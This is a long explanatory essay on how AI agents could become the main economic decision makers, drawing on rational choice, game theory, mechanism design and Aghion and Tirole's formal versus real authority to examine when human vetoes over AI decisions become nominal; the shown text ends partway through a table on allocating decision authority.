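# AI as the main economic decision maker, and what that changes in game theory and mechanism design

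## The standard theory of economic agents, games and mechanisms

Economics studies how people, firms and governments decide what to do with limited resources. Economists use the term "economic agent" for any decision maker with aims, some information and a set of options. A household that shops, a firm that sets a price and a central bank that sets an interest rate are all economic agents. Economists designed their models of agents for humans and the organisations they run. Software now makes some of the choices, and Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, ask how well models of humans would predict the behaviour of artificial agents spread across the economy. Answering this requires knowing what the standard theory assumes about decision makers, because some of its best-known results depend heavily on those assumptions and others hardly need them.

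### Rational choice and its limits

Economists call an agent rational if its choices are consistent, meaning that it chooses as if it were maximising one stable ranking of outcomes, given its beliefs. The ranking can be selfish, altruistic or strange, but it must be complete and transitive. It is complete if, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent, and transitive if an agent who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, also likes A at least as much as C.

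Stefánsson's *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk* sets out the usual defence of transitivity, the "money pump". Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea. If she starts with cocoa, she will pay a penny to swap it for coffee, another to swap the coffee for tea, and a third to swap the tea for cocoa. She then has the drink she started with and is three pence poorer, and the cycle can repeat. The defence of completeness is weaker. The game theorist Robert Aumann doubted in 1962 that rationality requires people to rank wildly hypothetical options they will never face.

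Most choices involve chance, and here the theory uses expected utility. Utility is a number that measures how desirable an outcome is to the agent. The expected utility of a lottery $L$ (any option with known probabilities) is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability:

$$EU(L) = \sum_k p_k \, u(O_k)$$

Suppose an agent can have either 40 dollars for certain or a coin flip that pays 100 dollars or nothing. The coin flip pays 50 dollars on average. But if the agent's utility is the square root of the money, the 40 dollars has a utility of about 6.3 and the coin flip has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so the agent takes the 40 dollars. An agent whose utility is proportional to the money takes the coin flip. Both agents are rational, but they have different attitudes to risk.

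John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent behaves as if it maximised expected utility whenever its preferences between lotteries are complete and transitive and meet a few further conditions. The most important of these, independence, requires the agent to ignore whatever two lotteries have in common when choosing between them. Utility, as Stefánsson stresses, is a numerical description of preferences, and it need not correspond to anything the agent recognises in itself. The theorem therefore applies to any agent whose preferences meet the conditions, human or not.

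Real decision makers fall well short of the classical model. Herbert Simon (1978), in his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, listed what the model requires: knowledge of every alternative, the ability to compute the consequences of each, certainty about how one will value those consequences now and later, and a single scale for comparing them, however different they are. As a young researcher in Milwaukee, he had watched two officials who jointly ran the city's playgrounds. They seemed to agree on the programme's aims but quarrelled constantly over whether to spend on maintenance or on play supervisors. According to textbook theory, they should have shifted money until the last dollar did equal good in either use. They couldn't, because nobody could measure how much good a dollar did. Each official instead replaced their shared goal with one that could be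 observed, and one judged spending by the state of the grounds while the other judged it by the supervised play.

Simon called choice under such limits bounded rationality. Its central idea is satisficing. For example, someone selling a house sets a price that is good enough and accepts the first offer that reaches it, raising the target if good offers come easily and lowering it if they don't. One can instead describe the seller as searching until the cost of waiting for another offer equals the expected gain. Simon objected that this calculation adds to a problem that was already too hard.

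Milton Friedman defended the classical theory by arguing that unrealistic assumptions do no harm if the predictions are good enough. Simon replied that the successful predictions often don't need those assumptions. For example, demand curves generally slope downward, but Gary Becker had shown that many decision rules, including irrational ones, produce that slope because a higher price changes what a buyer can afford. If the law of demand never depended much on how buyers think, it should still hold when the buyers are machines. Simon thought the classical theory was weakest where uncertainty is large and agents try to outguess one another, and in those settings it matters more what kind of agent is choosing.

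Economists commonly assume that agents have rational expectations, meaning that their forecasts of the future equal what the true model of the economy predicts. Individual forecasts can still be wrong, but the errors follow no pattern that an agent could have spotted and corrected.

### Games and equilibrium

A game is a situation in which the result of one agent's choice depends on what others choose. A description of a game lists the players, the strategies available to each, and the payoff each player receives from every combination of strategies.

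The most famous example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which a prosecutor tempts each of two suspects to confess and betray the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) also gives a version about trade. Bill has a blue cap and Rose has a red one, and each would rather have the other's. Each decides separately whether to give their cap to the other or keep it. If each values their own cap at 10 dollars, the other's at 30 and the pair at 40, the payoffs are those in the table, with Bill's listed first.

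| | Rose gives | Rose keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Bill gives** | 30, 30 | 0, 40 |
| **Bill keeps** | 40, 0 | 10, 10 |

If Rose gives, Bill gets 40 by keeping and 30 by giving. If Rose keeps, he gets 10 by keeping and nothing by giving. Keeping is better for him either way, and the same holds for her, so both keep their caps and get 10 each, when they could have had 30 each by giving.

That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Self-interested players can settle on such an outcome even if it is good for no one. Much of what contracts, courts and shops do is change the payoffs so that self-interested play leads to a better equilibrium.

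Repeating a game can also change how people play it. In 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, had a pair of colleagues play a prisoner's dilemma a hundred times, and the players did not settle into constant betrayal. John Nash, commenting on the draft, pointed out that people could hardly be expected to reason backwards through a hundred moves. He also saw that a game with no fixed end has other equilibria. Suppose that Bill and Rose meet repeatedly with new caps, and that after each meeting there is a probability $d$ of another. Each gives until the other keeps, and from then on always keeps. Giving every time is worth $30/(1-d)$ to Bill. Keeping is worth 40 now and 10 at each later meeting, or $40 + 10d/(1-d)$. Giving is at least as good whenever $d$ is one third or more. Rival sellers can keep prices high in the same way, without ever communicating.

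### Choosing the rules

Game theory predicts how agents will play under given rules, while mechanism design starts from a desired outcome and looks for rules that would lead self-interested agents to produce it. Leonid Hurwicz, who founded the field, defined a mechanism as a system in which participants send messages and a fixed rule turns those messages into an outcome. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) explains that this is difficult because the messages carry private information, which participants will distort or falsify when they benefit from doing so.

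Auctions show the problem and one neat solution. In a first-price sealed-bid auction everyone submits a secret bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays that bid. In 1961 William Vickrey proposed that the highest bidder should win but pay only the second-highest bid, a change that Scientific American's *How Honesty Won This Economist a Nobel Prize* credits with inspiring auctions now used in online commerce. Consider a bidder in Vickrey's auction to whom the object is worth 100 dollars. Her profit depends on her own bid and on the highest bid among her rivals:

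| Highest rival bid | She bids 70 | She bids 100 | She bids 130 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 80 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 120 | 0 | 0 | −20 |

Bidding 100 is never worse for her than any other bid, whatever her rivals do. Her bid determines only whether she wins, and someone else's bid sets the price. If she bids less than 100, she may miss a bargain, and if she bids more, she may buy at a loss. A strategy that is best regardless of what others do is called a dominant strategy, and here it is to bid her true value. This assumes that the bidders don't collude and that the seller can't submit a fake bid just below the top one.

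In a first-price auction, an honest bid earns nothing, since the winner pays exactly what the object is worth to her. To profit, she has to bid less, and how much less depends on her rivals' bids. Suppose the object is worth 80 dollars to her, and her one rival, whose value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 dollars, bids half his value. A bid of 40 then wins 80% of the time and earns 40 when it wins, for an expected profit of 32 dollars. Bids of 30 and 50 both yield 30. If she learns that the rival bids only a quarter of his value, her best bid drops to 25. The economist Lucking-Reiley also notes that a bidder who expects low bids from others bids less herself. With two honest bidders, Vickrey's rule would give her the same expected profit of 32 dollars, but she would not have to guess how her rival bids.

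A mechanism is truthful, or incentive compatible, when reporting one's real preferences is one's best strategy. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, states the strong form, in which honesty is a dominant strategy, as an inequality. In simplified notation it reads:

$$U(F(t, s), t) \ge U(F(r, s), t)$$

Here $t$ is the agent's true private information, $r$ is any false report, $s$ stands for everyone else's reports, $F$ is the rule that determines the outcome, and $U$ is the agent's utility, which depends on the outcome and on $t$. The inequality must hold for every agent and every set of reports. A weaker form requires only that honesty be best on average when the others are honest too.

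The revelation principle says that for every equilibrium of every mechanism, there is a truthful mechanism with the same outcome. A rule that lets people lie therefore can't achieve more than every honest one. The first-price auction illustrates the proof. Suppose a mediator asks both bidders for their values and enters half of each answer as a bid. A bidder with a value of 80 who answers honestly gets a bid of 40, which she would have chosen herself. If she answers 60, she gets a bid of 30, which was available to her before and was worse. She has no reason to understate her value because the mediator already shades her bid.

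Designers can therefore consider only truthful mechanisms and still find the best result that any rules could achieve. Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, works through a case with one seller and one buyer. The object is worth either 0 or 80 dollars to the seller and either 20 or 100 to the buyer, all equally likely, and each side knows only its own value. Under the natural rule of trading whenever the buyer values the object more, at the price halfway between the two reports, the seller can gain by lying. A seller with a value of 0 who reports it truthfully gets 10 or 50 dollars, 30 on average; if he claims 80, he gets 90 dollars half of the time, an average of 45. A rule that sometimes cancels a trade can remove this incentive. When the reports are 0 and 20, or 80 and 100, Myerson lets the sale go ahead with probability 5/6, at 20 dollars in the first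 case and 80 in the second. The seller with a value of 0 then expects 33.33 dollars from either report, so he gains nothing by lying. However, in one meeting out of twelve, a sale that would have helped both sides does not happen.

The principle assumes a trustworthy mediator who hears each party separately. In Myerson's example, a seller with a value of 0 who found out that the buyer had reported 100 would go back to lying, for an expected 66.67 dollars instead of 50. The principle also assumes that participants play their equilibrium strategies, which requires that they can work them out. A truthful equilibrium may not be the only one, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences warns that the participants might settle on a worse one, a problem that Eric Maskin's implementation theory addresses. Finally, each participant in the textbook setting reports for itself, and a delegate that reports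 on someone's behalf complicates the principle.

### Principals, delegates and AI agents

People acting for others already carry out much economic activity. Myerson traces the concern with overseeing them to Xenophon, who wrote some 2,400 years ago about a model citizen who went out to his farm to monitor and motivate the workers. In modern terms, the farm's owner is a principal, the person or firm on whose behalf someone else decides. The literature calls the one who decides the agent, but "agent" can also mean any other decision maker, so "delegate" is clearer.

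The principal-agent problem arises when a principal and an agent want different things and the principal cannot see everything the agent knows or does. Economists call the problem adverse selection when the agent has hidden information. For example, a contractor who knows that a job is easy may say that it is hard. They call it moral hazard when the agent's actions are hidden. Suppose that careful work costs a shop manager the equivalent of 6,000 dollars in effort and raises the chance of a profitable year from 50% to 80%. On a flat salary, the manager gains nothing by taking care. If the owner offers a bonus for a profitable year, careful work makes the manager 30 percentage points more likely to receive it, so the bonus must be at least 20,000 dollars for the expected gain to cover the effort.

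Delegation is easy when aims don't conflict. Simon used this idea to explain the ordinary employment contract. An employer cannot say in advance which letters will need typing, and the secretary doesn't much mind which, so both gain by leaving the choice until later.

An AI agent is software that takes instructions, plans and acts by itself. The typical agent in 2026 runs on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text, and can find a product, haggle over it and pay. Older trading, bidding and pricing programs each did one job by a rule that a programmer wrote, such as raising a bid in fixed steps up to 50 dollars, selling a share if it fell below a set price, or undercutting the cheapest rival by a cent. Anyone who read the code knew what the program would do. (Some pricing programs learn their rule by trial and error, though a programmer still specifies the profit they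 should pursue.) An instruction like "Find me a good used bicycle" leaves far more open, and no line of code defines "good". Hadfield and Koh describe how developers first train the model to predict the next word and then adjust it towards answers that human raters would favour or that fit a set of written principles. They compare the result to an incomplete contract, because developers cannot fully specify what a model should aim for, just as employers cannot write down what a worker should do in every situation. So although AI agents are optimisers, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing".

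## What it means for machines to be the main decision makers, and the argument that they will be

Programs already make many economic choices, from bids for advertising space to orders for shares, but people still decide much more in some cases than in others. The table shows five degrees of machine decision-making, using the example of a household that needs a washing machine.

| What the machine does | In the household | What people still choose |
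|---|---|---|
| Advises | Recommends three models | Which one to buy, if any |
| Carries out a choice | Orders the model the owner picked once it costs less than 500 dollars | The model and the price |
| Chooses within limits | Picks and buys any quiet model under 600 dollars | The budget and the requirements |
| Chooses the limits | Decides how much of the family's income goes on appliances | What the family wants from its money |
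| Chooses the goals | Decides whether the family should save more, travel more or work less | At most, whether to keep the machine |

A machine that chooses within limits is an agent in the economic sense, because it picks from a set of options according to a ranking, though someone else supplies the ranking. A machine that chooses the goals supplies the ranking too. How much a machine decides is a separate question from whose wants its choices serve. A machine could run a family's whole budget exactly as the family would wish, and a machine that only gives advice could lead the family to bad decisions.

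### When a veto stops being a decision

The table shows who is supposed to decide, who may not be the one who actually does. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes "formal authority", the right to decide, from "real authority", effective control over decisions. A superior who is free to overrule a subordinate at any time may still approve his proposal, because she knows much less about the options and might pick something worse.

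In their model, a principal and a subordinate each try to learn what a set of possible projects is worth. The principal succeeds with probability $E$ and then picks her favourite, which is worth $B$ to her. If she fails and the subordinate succeeds, which he does with probability $e$, he proposes his own favourite and she approves it. His favourite is worth $\alpha B$ to her on average, where $\alpha$ measures how far their interests agree. If investigating costs her $g(E)$, she can expect:

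$$u_P = E B + (1 - E)\, e\, \alpha B - g(E)$$

Suppose her best project is worth 100 dollars to her and his favourite is worth 80 to her on average. He learns the payoffs 95% of the time and she learns them 10% of the time. She then makes the choice in 10% of cases and he makes it in 85.5%. In the other 4.5%, neither knows the payoffs and nothing happens. She has formal authority over every decision but real authority over only one in ten. His knowledge raises her expected payoff from 10 dollars to 78.40 dollars, before the cost of investigating.

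She also has less reason to check as the subordinate improves. Raising $E$ by one percentage point gains her $(1 - e\alpha)B/100$, or 24 cents in this example. If he always knew the payoffs and his favourite were worth 95 dollars to her, the same extra effort would gain her 5 cents. Aghion and Tirole showed that a principal also investigates less when she has many subordinates to supervise or when a decision is urgent.

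A superior who seldom overrules anyone may still be in control. She may understand a proposal, dislike it and let it through because it matters little to her and she wants her staff to show initiative. Aghion and Tirole distinguished this from rubber-stamping. They also noted that subordinates may hold back proposals they expect her to reject, so a count of overrulings understates her influence.

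Whether a person with a veto is still deciding depends on how she would treat a bad proposal. She has stopped deciding about a class of choices when the outcomes don't depend on what she would want if she understood the choices. To avoid this, according to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), reviewers need adequate information, competence, time and a practical ability to refuse. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) has a similar list, which includes the chance to see objections and ask for further checks.

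Machines are the main economic decision makers if they have real authority over most economic choices, weighted by how much depends on each one. The weighting is needed because one decision to build a factory can matter more than a great many advertising bids. If every choice counted equally, machines would probably be the main decision makers already, because advertising programs enter billions of bids.

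### Four cases

An advertiser gives an autobidder a monthly budget and a target, such as five dollars of sales for each dollar spent. The program then decides what to bid each time someone opens a web page with an available advertising slot. The advertiser never sees or vetoes individual bids, so the program has both formal and real authority over them, within limits that a person set. If the advertiser cannot judge what the budget should be and accepts whatever figure the advertising platform's software recommends, that software has real authority over the budget as well.

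An index fund's software decides much less than the autobidder does, although the fund looks more automatic. The fund can trade billions of dollars' worth of shares without anyone there forming a view about any company. Its software follows a rule, such as holding the companies in the S&P 500 in proportion to their market value, and a committee of people chooses those companies. If a learning program replaced the committee, a machine would be choosing within limits, though the fund's trades might look the same from outside.

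A shopping agent that has 300 dollars to spend on "a good used bicycle" and can pay by itself chooses within limits. If it instead shows its owner three bicycles and she picks one, it has formally only advised her. But if it found 500 bicycles for sale, it rejected 497 of them and she rejected two. Whoever controls the list of alternatives can shape a decision without the right of final approval, a point that *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* makes about research teams. The owner keeps real authority to the extent that she could recognise a poor shortlist, perhaps because she looked through some of the listings herself.

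The hardest case is a company whose board approves whatever its AI proposes. The directors may read each plan, test its assumptions and agree with it, in which case the AI is a good adviser. Or they may approve because none of them can tell a good plan from a bad one. The minutes would look the same either way, but an auditor could test the directors by slipping in a seriously flawed plan and seeing whether they catch it. If they don't, the AI has real authority over whatever it proposes, which might be purchases within a budget, the budget itself or the company's purpose.

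In some workplaces, AI already makes decisions that people are responsible for. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) is a study of workers who use AI in healthcare, finance and management. In the finance cases, the AI system had authority over the key decision, and staff had to explain that decision to the customer.

### How much machines already decide

Machines have taken on the most decision-making where choices are small, fast and numerous. In 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission noted that high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, was typically estimated at half or more of the volume in US shares. The European Securities and Markets Authority put it at 24% or 43% of the value traded in a sample of European shares in 2013, depending on whether it counted only specialist firms or every firm with very short-lived orders. These figures are old,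 and they measure trading rather than decisions. Many trading programs only split up a large order that a fund manager has already chosen, so that it moves the price less.

The Interactive Advertising Bureau and the accountancy firm PwC estimate that US revenue from programmatic advertising, in which software buys and sells the ad space, was about 135 billion dollars in 2024, roughly half of all US internet advertising revenue. People still set the budgets for most programmatic advertising.

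Prices set by programs are harder to count in retail because sellers rarely say how they set prices. Chen, Mislove and Wilson (2016) tracked 1,641 best-selling products on Amazon and found more than 500 sellers whose prices followed those of rivals so closely that a program was probably setting them. The practice has spread beyond websites, and Hadfield and Koh date its arrival in Germany's retail petrol market to 2017.

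AI's share of consumer purchases depends almost entirely on whether one counts the purchases AI agents made or those AI influenced. On Black Friday 2026, more than half of shoppers used AI to choose (Manic, 2026, *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday*). AI agents placed about one order in 6,150, or 0.016%.

Most published figures measure AI's influence on shoppers. PYMNTS's *48% of Online Shoppers Now Use AI Before Buying* (2026) gives its figure in the title, and The Agile Brand Guide's *The First Agentic Holiday Season* (2026) puts the share of shoppers starting Cyber Week, the five days from Thanksgiving, with AI at one in five. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that AI traffic to US retail sites was 91% higher that day than a year earlier, but a visit may not lead to a purchase, and a person may make any purchase that follows.

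The same caution applies to market forecasts. EMARKETER's *Retail's AI reckoning* (2026) puts "AI-driven commerce" at just under 50 billion dollars in 2026, or roughly 3% of US online sales, and projects 15% by 2030. That 3% is more than 180 times the agents' share of Black Friday orders. Unless agents buy much more on other days or place unusually large orders, people must have completed nearly all of these purchases themselves, with AI only influencing them. Of the few orders that agents did place, 53% came from a single product, Meta's Muse, according to data from Forter, a fraud-prevention firm, in The Agile Brand Guide's *Yesterday's Marketing Technology & AI News* (2026).

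### Where the idea comes from

The idea that economists should prepare for machine decision makers is older than these shopping agents. In 2015 the computer scientists David Parkes and Michael Wellman wrote in *Science* that AI researchers were in effect trying to build *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational agent of economic theory. They called the machine version *machina economicus*. They thought economists' theories about designing rules for rational agents might suit such machines better than they suit people, and asked what rules an economy of AIs would need if the researchers came close to succeeding.

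Marwala and Hurwitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Theories*, argued more broadly that machines already made many market decisions and would make more, so economists should revise theories built around human choice, from supply and demand to game theory and mechanism design. They expected machines to act more like the rational agents of textbook theory than people do, because fear, greed, bias and missing information distort human choices. They also made predictions about forecasting and market efficiency. Much of this is assertion. Their main example is the stock exchange, where software has replaced traders on the floor, and success there is weak evidence about hiring or investment. The publisher of their book-length version, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Theory*, advertised its subject as unstudied, although Parkes and Wellman's article had appeared two years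 earlier. The experimental economist Charles Noussair also lectured on the idea in 2017.

Two chapters for a National Bureau of Economic Research volume took it up again in 2025. Hadfield and Koh asked how AI agents would affect markets, firms and the law. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, focused on agents that shop, negotiate and sell for people. They argued that such agents would sharply cut the cost of using markets, which includes the work of learning prices, haggling, writing contracts and checking that the other side keeps them. They expected people to shift towards judgement and oversight as agents took over tasks, a smaller change than machines making most economic choices.

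Together, this work suggests an argument for the stronger conclusion that machines will be the main decision makers. Machines choose better or more cheaply than people, so owners hand choices over to them, and owners who refuse lose out to competitors. As machines make more of the choices, the veto that people keep becomes nominal.

### Machines choose better, or more cheaply

Machines could become the main decision makers without choosing better than people do. Shahidi and colleagues expect people to use agents for decisions they would otherwise make badly, and also for decisions that an agent makes no better, or even somewhat worse, but with far less time and effort on their part. Suppose a careful buyer can save 60 dollars on a laptop by comparing offers for four hours. If she values her time at 15 dollars an hour, she gains nothing by searching. An agent that saves her only 40 dollars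 and charges one dollar leaves her 39 dollars better off.

There is also evidence that machines sometimes choose better. Hadfield and Koh cite a fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky in which handing the whole task to AI gave better results than combining AI with people. Shahidi and colleagues cite a study by Jabarian and Henkel in which job seekers interviewed by an AI had better outcomes than those interviewed by a human. Both tasks repeat many times and have measurable results, unlike some economic choices.

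In *Prediction, Judgment and Uncertainty*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2017) gave a reason to doubt that such successes extend to whole decisions. They treated AI as an improvement in prediction and used "judgment" for the separate work of determining what each possible result would be worth. A machine might forecast that a second shop has a 70% chance of doing well, but the owner still has to work out whether that chance is worth the money and the lost evenings.

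A machine can learn some of people's preferences from their past choices, as film recommendation systems do. How well this works depends on the choice. Shahidi and colleagues point out that someone selling a house mostly cares about the price and how quickly the sale goes through. A buyer may care about dozens of things, including schools, layout, commuting time and style, and may be unable to say how she would trade one for another. Machines are therefore likely to take over selling houses before choosing them.

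Phelan (2020), in *Can Entrepreneurship Be Learned by Intelligent Machines?*, argued that AI of the kind then available could not replace entrepreneurs. He started from Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that useful economic knowledge consists largely of facts about particular people, times and places, which no central planner could gather and process in time. Phelan thought computing power was no longer the obstacle. Advocates of computerised planning had imagined an economy of 10 million products, and a supercomputer of the time could have solved its equations in about 1,000 seconds. He also accepted that live data might capture much of the local knowledge.

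He objected that the equations need a complete list of each resource's possible uses and what each use would pay, which nobody can write in advance. Entrepreneurs find new uses by imagining what other people would want and by seeing problems differently from others. He wrote that a chess program could search through legal moves but could not apply its knowledge of chess to draughts or Go.

The part of this argument that relied on programs being narrow is now out of date. By late 2026 a single general-purpose model can write software, negotiate a price and prove new theorems. Like a human entrepreneur, it doesn't need a complete list of uses, because it can propose a new one and see whether anyone pays. Shahidi and colleagues add that an agent can keep trying after repeated failures at much lower cost than a person.

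Hayek's point about local knowledge holds up better. A shopkeeper may know that her best customer is moving away because the two of them talked at the school gate. A machine can't act on that, however able it is, until someone tells it. So the premise is strongest for choices whose aims are easy to state and whose facts are already in a database. Those are also the choices machines have taken over so far.

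### Owners hand the choices over

Shahidi and colleagues expect AI agents to catch on first in markets where people commonly pay someone to act for them, such as an estate agent, headhunter or financial adviser. Mousicos (2026), in *Agentic AI*, took the success of Meta's Muse as a sign that consumers want agents to make purchases. Whether delegating to an agent serves a person depends on the task and on how well she can convey what she wants.

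The Black Friday figures are evidence against a quick handover. Most of the shoppers who had an AI adviser evidently still made the purchase themselves. Some may have had no choice, though, because an agent can buy only from a seller that accepts it. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) describes retailers as split over how much access to give agents, and says Amazon blocks those of other companies. It is therefore hard to tell from the one order in 6,150 how much shoppers would delegate if every shop allowed it.

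Firms have their own reasons to keep decisions with people. Athey, Bryan and Gans, in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, modelled a principal who can give a decision to an employee or to an AI whose choices match her aims more closely. If she also needs the employee to work to learn about the options, she may leave the decision with him, since he has less reason to learn about a choice he won't make. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) notes that regulation, professional standards and the wish to appear legitimate can also lead organisations to delay or reject a technology. In the healthcare cases of *From Tool to Agent*, for instance, the AI suggested diagnoses and the clinicians kept the final decision.

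All of these reasons could weaken over time, as shops may open up and regulators may change their rules. But owners do not automatically hand choices over to machines that choose better, so the argument depends on competition to push reluctant owners to do so.

### Competition punishes those who refuse

Consider two grocers that each keep three cents of every dollar of sales as profit. One hands its purchasing to software, which cuts its costs by two cents per dollar of sales, and lowers its prices by the same amount. The other has to match those prices and keep only one cent, or lose customers. If it can't afford either for long, it must automate its purchasing or close, whatever its owners think of AI.

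In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) describe how trading programs in securities markets exploit small price differences faster than any person can react, so human traders have no chance at those gains. They think something similar could happen in bargaining, with AI assistants negotiating at very high speed, because early studies found that more capable assistants get better deals for their users. A shopper with a weak agent would get worse deals than one with a strong agent, and a shopper who haggled in person might do worse still.

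The handover need not make anyone better off. Shahidi and colleagues warn that adopting agents can be rational for each consumer and firm even though the overall result is poor. That would make the handover regrettable, but no less likely. In the exchange of caps, Bill and Rose also had good reasons for choices that left them both with less.

The pressure to hand decisions to machines is weaker where competition is weak. A firm with few rivals can keep its human buyers for years, and a platform as large as Amazon can refuse other companies' agents and still have customers. Firms can also suffer market losses if they hand over too much too soon. In the Flash Crash of 2010, which automated trading probably made worse, about one trillion dollars of market value vanished within 15 minutes. Hadfield and Koh add that copies of one AI may all make the same mistake, so errors that would cancel out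 among people could add up.

Daneke (2020), in *Machina-economicus or homo-complexicus*, attacked the view of the economy behind such arguments. He thought mainstream economists had spent decades defending an unrealistic rational agent, and that AI would let them rebuild it in software instead of giving it up. He preferred to treat the economy as a complex adaptive system, in which many different agents keep adjusting to one another and may never settle into equilibrium. Bubbles and crashes may then be normal, and early accidents can decide which technology wins. If so, competition won't reliably select the machines that make the best decisions.

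The article is a polemic, and Daneke tested none of this. Even if he is right, his critique does little to show that people will keep making the decisions. He expected commercial and military pressure to spread AI whatever its flaws, and he feared that people would lose control over their own lives as a result. He rejected Marwala and Hurwitz's further claim that markets would work more as the textbook describes if machines made the decisions.

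### The human veto becomes nominal

The last premise rests mostly on Aghion and Tirole's model. A principal checks less when her delegate is able, when she has many delegates and when time is short, and AI agents strengthen all three conditions at once. A manager with eight hours has 16 minutes for each of 30 proposals, but only about 14 seconds for each of 2,000. Tomašev and colleagues note that AI systems can make thousands of decisions in an instant, which will often rule out human oversight in real time. Oversight can also weaken when decisions come at an ordinary pace. In the management cases of *From Tool to Agent*, workers organised their work around the AI's output by default, and one compared the system to a new manager.

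It may even be more efficient to let the AI make the final decision. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Zhong in which several agents handle a task in turn, and each may correct an error or add one. Each agent's score is its chance of correcting an error divided by its chance of introducing one, and the agent with the highest score should go last. Suppose that half of a firm's draft decisions are wrong. The manager corrects 60% of the wrong ones and spoils 5% of the good ones, while an AI corrects 80% and spoils 10%. Their scores are 12 and 8, so the manager should go last, which leaves about 10% of decisions wrong instead of 12%. If the AI improves and spoils only 4%, its score rises to 20. It should then go last, which leaves 7.6% wrong instead of 9.2%. The manager's review still reduces errors, but the AI now makes the final decision.

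People can keep a veto real in several ways. Aghion and Tirole point out that a principal who can't judge a proposal herself may still be able to withhold approval until the delegate gives her evidence that it isn't harmful. This works only if she can verify the evidence. She can also let the delegate act first and reverse its decisions later. If reversing a decision costs $10,000, she will step in only when she discovers that it is costing her more than that, so she keeps some control of large matters but gives up control of small ones. Or she can accept fewer proposals and lose whatever the others would have earned. A competitor that approves proposals without reading them may then overtake her, at least until one of them proves disastrous.

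An owner can also delegate some decisions and keep others. Aghion and Tirole's model predicts that, leaving aside the effect on a subordinate's initiative, principals will delegate the decisions that matter little to them and keep those that matter most. A company can let software buy its paper and still have its directors spend a month on a merger. Choices within set limits come up too often and too fast for anyone to review each one, and the veto over them is already nominal or absent. Decisions about budgets and goals are rare enough for people to study, but people will keep real authority over them only if they can still judge a machine's proposals without relying on that machine.

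## When handing a decision to a machine serves the person who hands it over

A person can lose real authority over a decision and still be better off, as most patients are when a surgeon decides where to cut. Delegation serves her if the delegate's choices are good enough by her own standards, given what she saves by not making them herself.

### The trade-off between quality and effort

Shahidi and colleagues describe the demand for AI agents as a trade-off between the quality of a decision and the effort it takes. One can write this as an inequality. Delegating serves the principal if:

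$$w\,(h_0 - h_1) > (M_1 - M_0) + G + f$$

The left side is the value of the time she saves. An hour is worth $w$ to her, she would need $h_0$ hours to decide alone, and she needs $h_1$ hours to instruct and check the delegate. On the right, $M_1$ is the expected cost of the delegate's mistakes, such as overlooking a cheaper offer, and $M_0$ is the expected cost of her own. $G$ is the cost of the preference gap, the difference between what the delegate chooses and what she would want if she knew the same facts. The delegate's fee is $f$.

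Suppose she values her time at 20 dollars an hour and is considering an AI agent for two tasks, with these costs in dollars:

| | Hotel for a conference | Flat for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Value of time saved | 55 | 700 |
| Agent's mistakes minus her own | 10 − 30 = −20 | 200 − 600 = −400 |
| Preference gap | 25 | 1,200 |
| Fee | 2 | 50 |
| Net gain from delegating | 48 | −150 |

The agent's mistakes do her less harm than her own in both tasks, and it saves her far more time on the flat. She should still choose the flat herself, because living in one that suits her slightly less is as bad for her as losing 100 dollars a month. If better instructions cut that loss to 80 dollars a month, she would gain 90 dollars by delegating.

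Sometimes the alternative to delegating is doing nothing. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to take on tasks that people would never have attempted themselves. Someone who would not spend an hour disputing an eight-dollar bank charge loses the eight dollars. An agent that wins half of such disputes and charges one dollar per dispute leaves her three dollars better off on average, even if she would have argued the case better herself.

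The inequality holds the person's own mistakes fixed. But in a firm, an employee who works alongside a good machine may make more mistakes, because they have less reason to be careful.

### Why a firm may prefer a worse machine

Athey and colleagues adapted Aghion and Tirole's model of authority to study this. An AI now investigates the projects in place of the firm's owner. It succeeds with probability $E$ and picks her favourite, worth $B$ to her. As before, the employee succeeds with probability $e$, which rises with his effort, and picks his own favourite, worth $\alpha B$ to her. Whichever of them has authority decides if it knows the payoffs, and otherwise accepts the other's recommendation. If the AI has authority, the owner expects:

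$$u_P = E B + (1 - E)\, e\, \alpha B$$

If the employee has authority, she expects:

$$u_P = e\, \alpha B + (1 - e)\, E B$$

These are not easy to compare because $e$ differs between them. When the AI has authority, the employee's findings matter only if the AI fails, so he puts in less effort. When he has authority, his findings always matter, though he still works less hard if he finds the AI's choice acceptable.

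Suppose the owner's favourite project is worth 100 dollars to her and half as much to the employee as his own. His favourite is worth 90 dollars to her, and without any AI he would learn the payoffs 80% of the time. If the cost of his effort rises with its square, the model gives these results:

| How often the AI succeeds | Employee succeeds if the AI has authority | Owner's payoff | Employee succeeds if he has authority | Owner's payoff |
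|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 80% | 72.00 | 80% | 72.00 |
| 30% | 56% | 65.28 | 68% | 70.80 |
| 60% | 32% | 71.52 | 56% | 76.80 |
| 90% | 8% | 90.72 | 44% | 90.00 |

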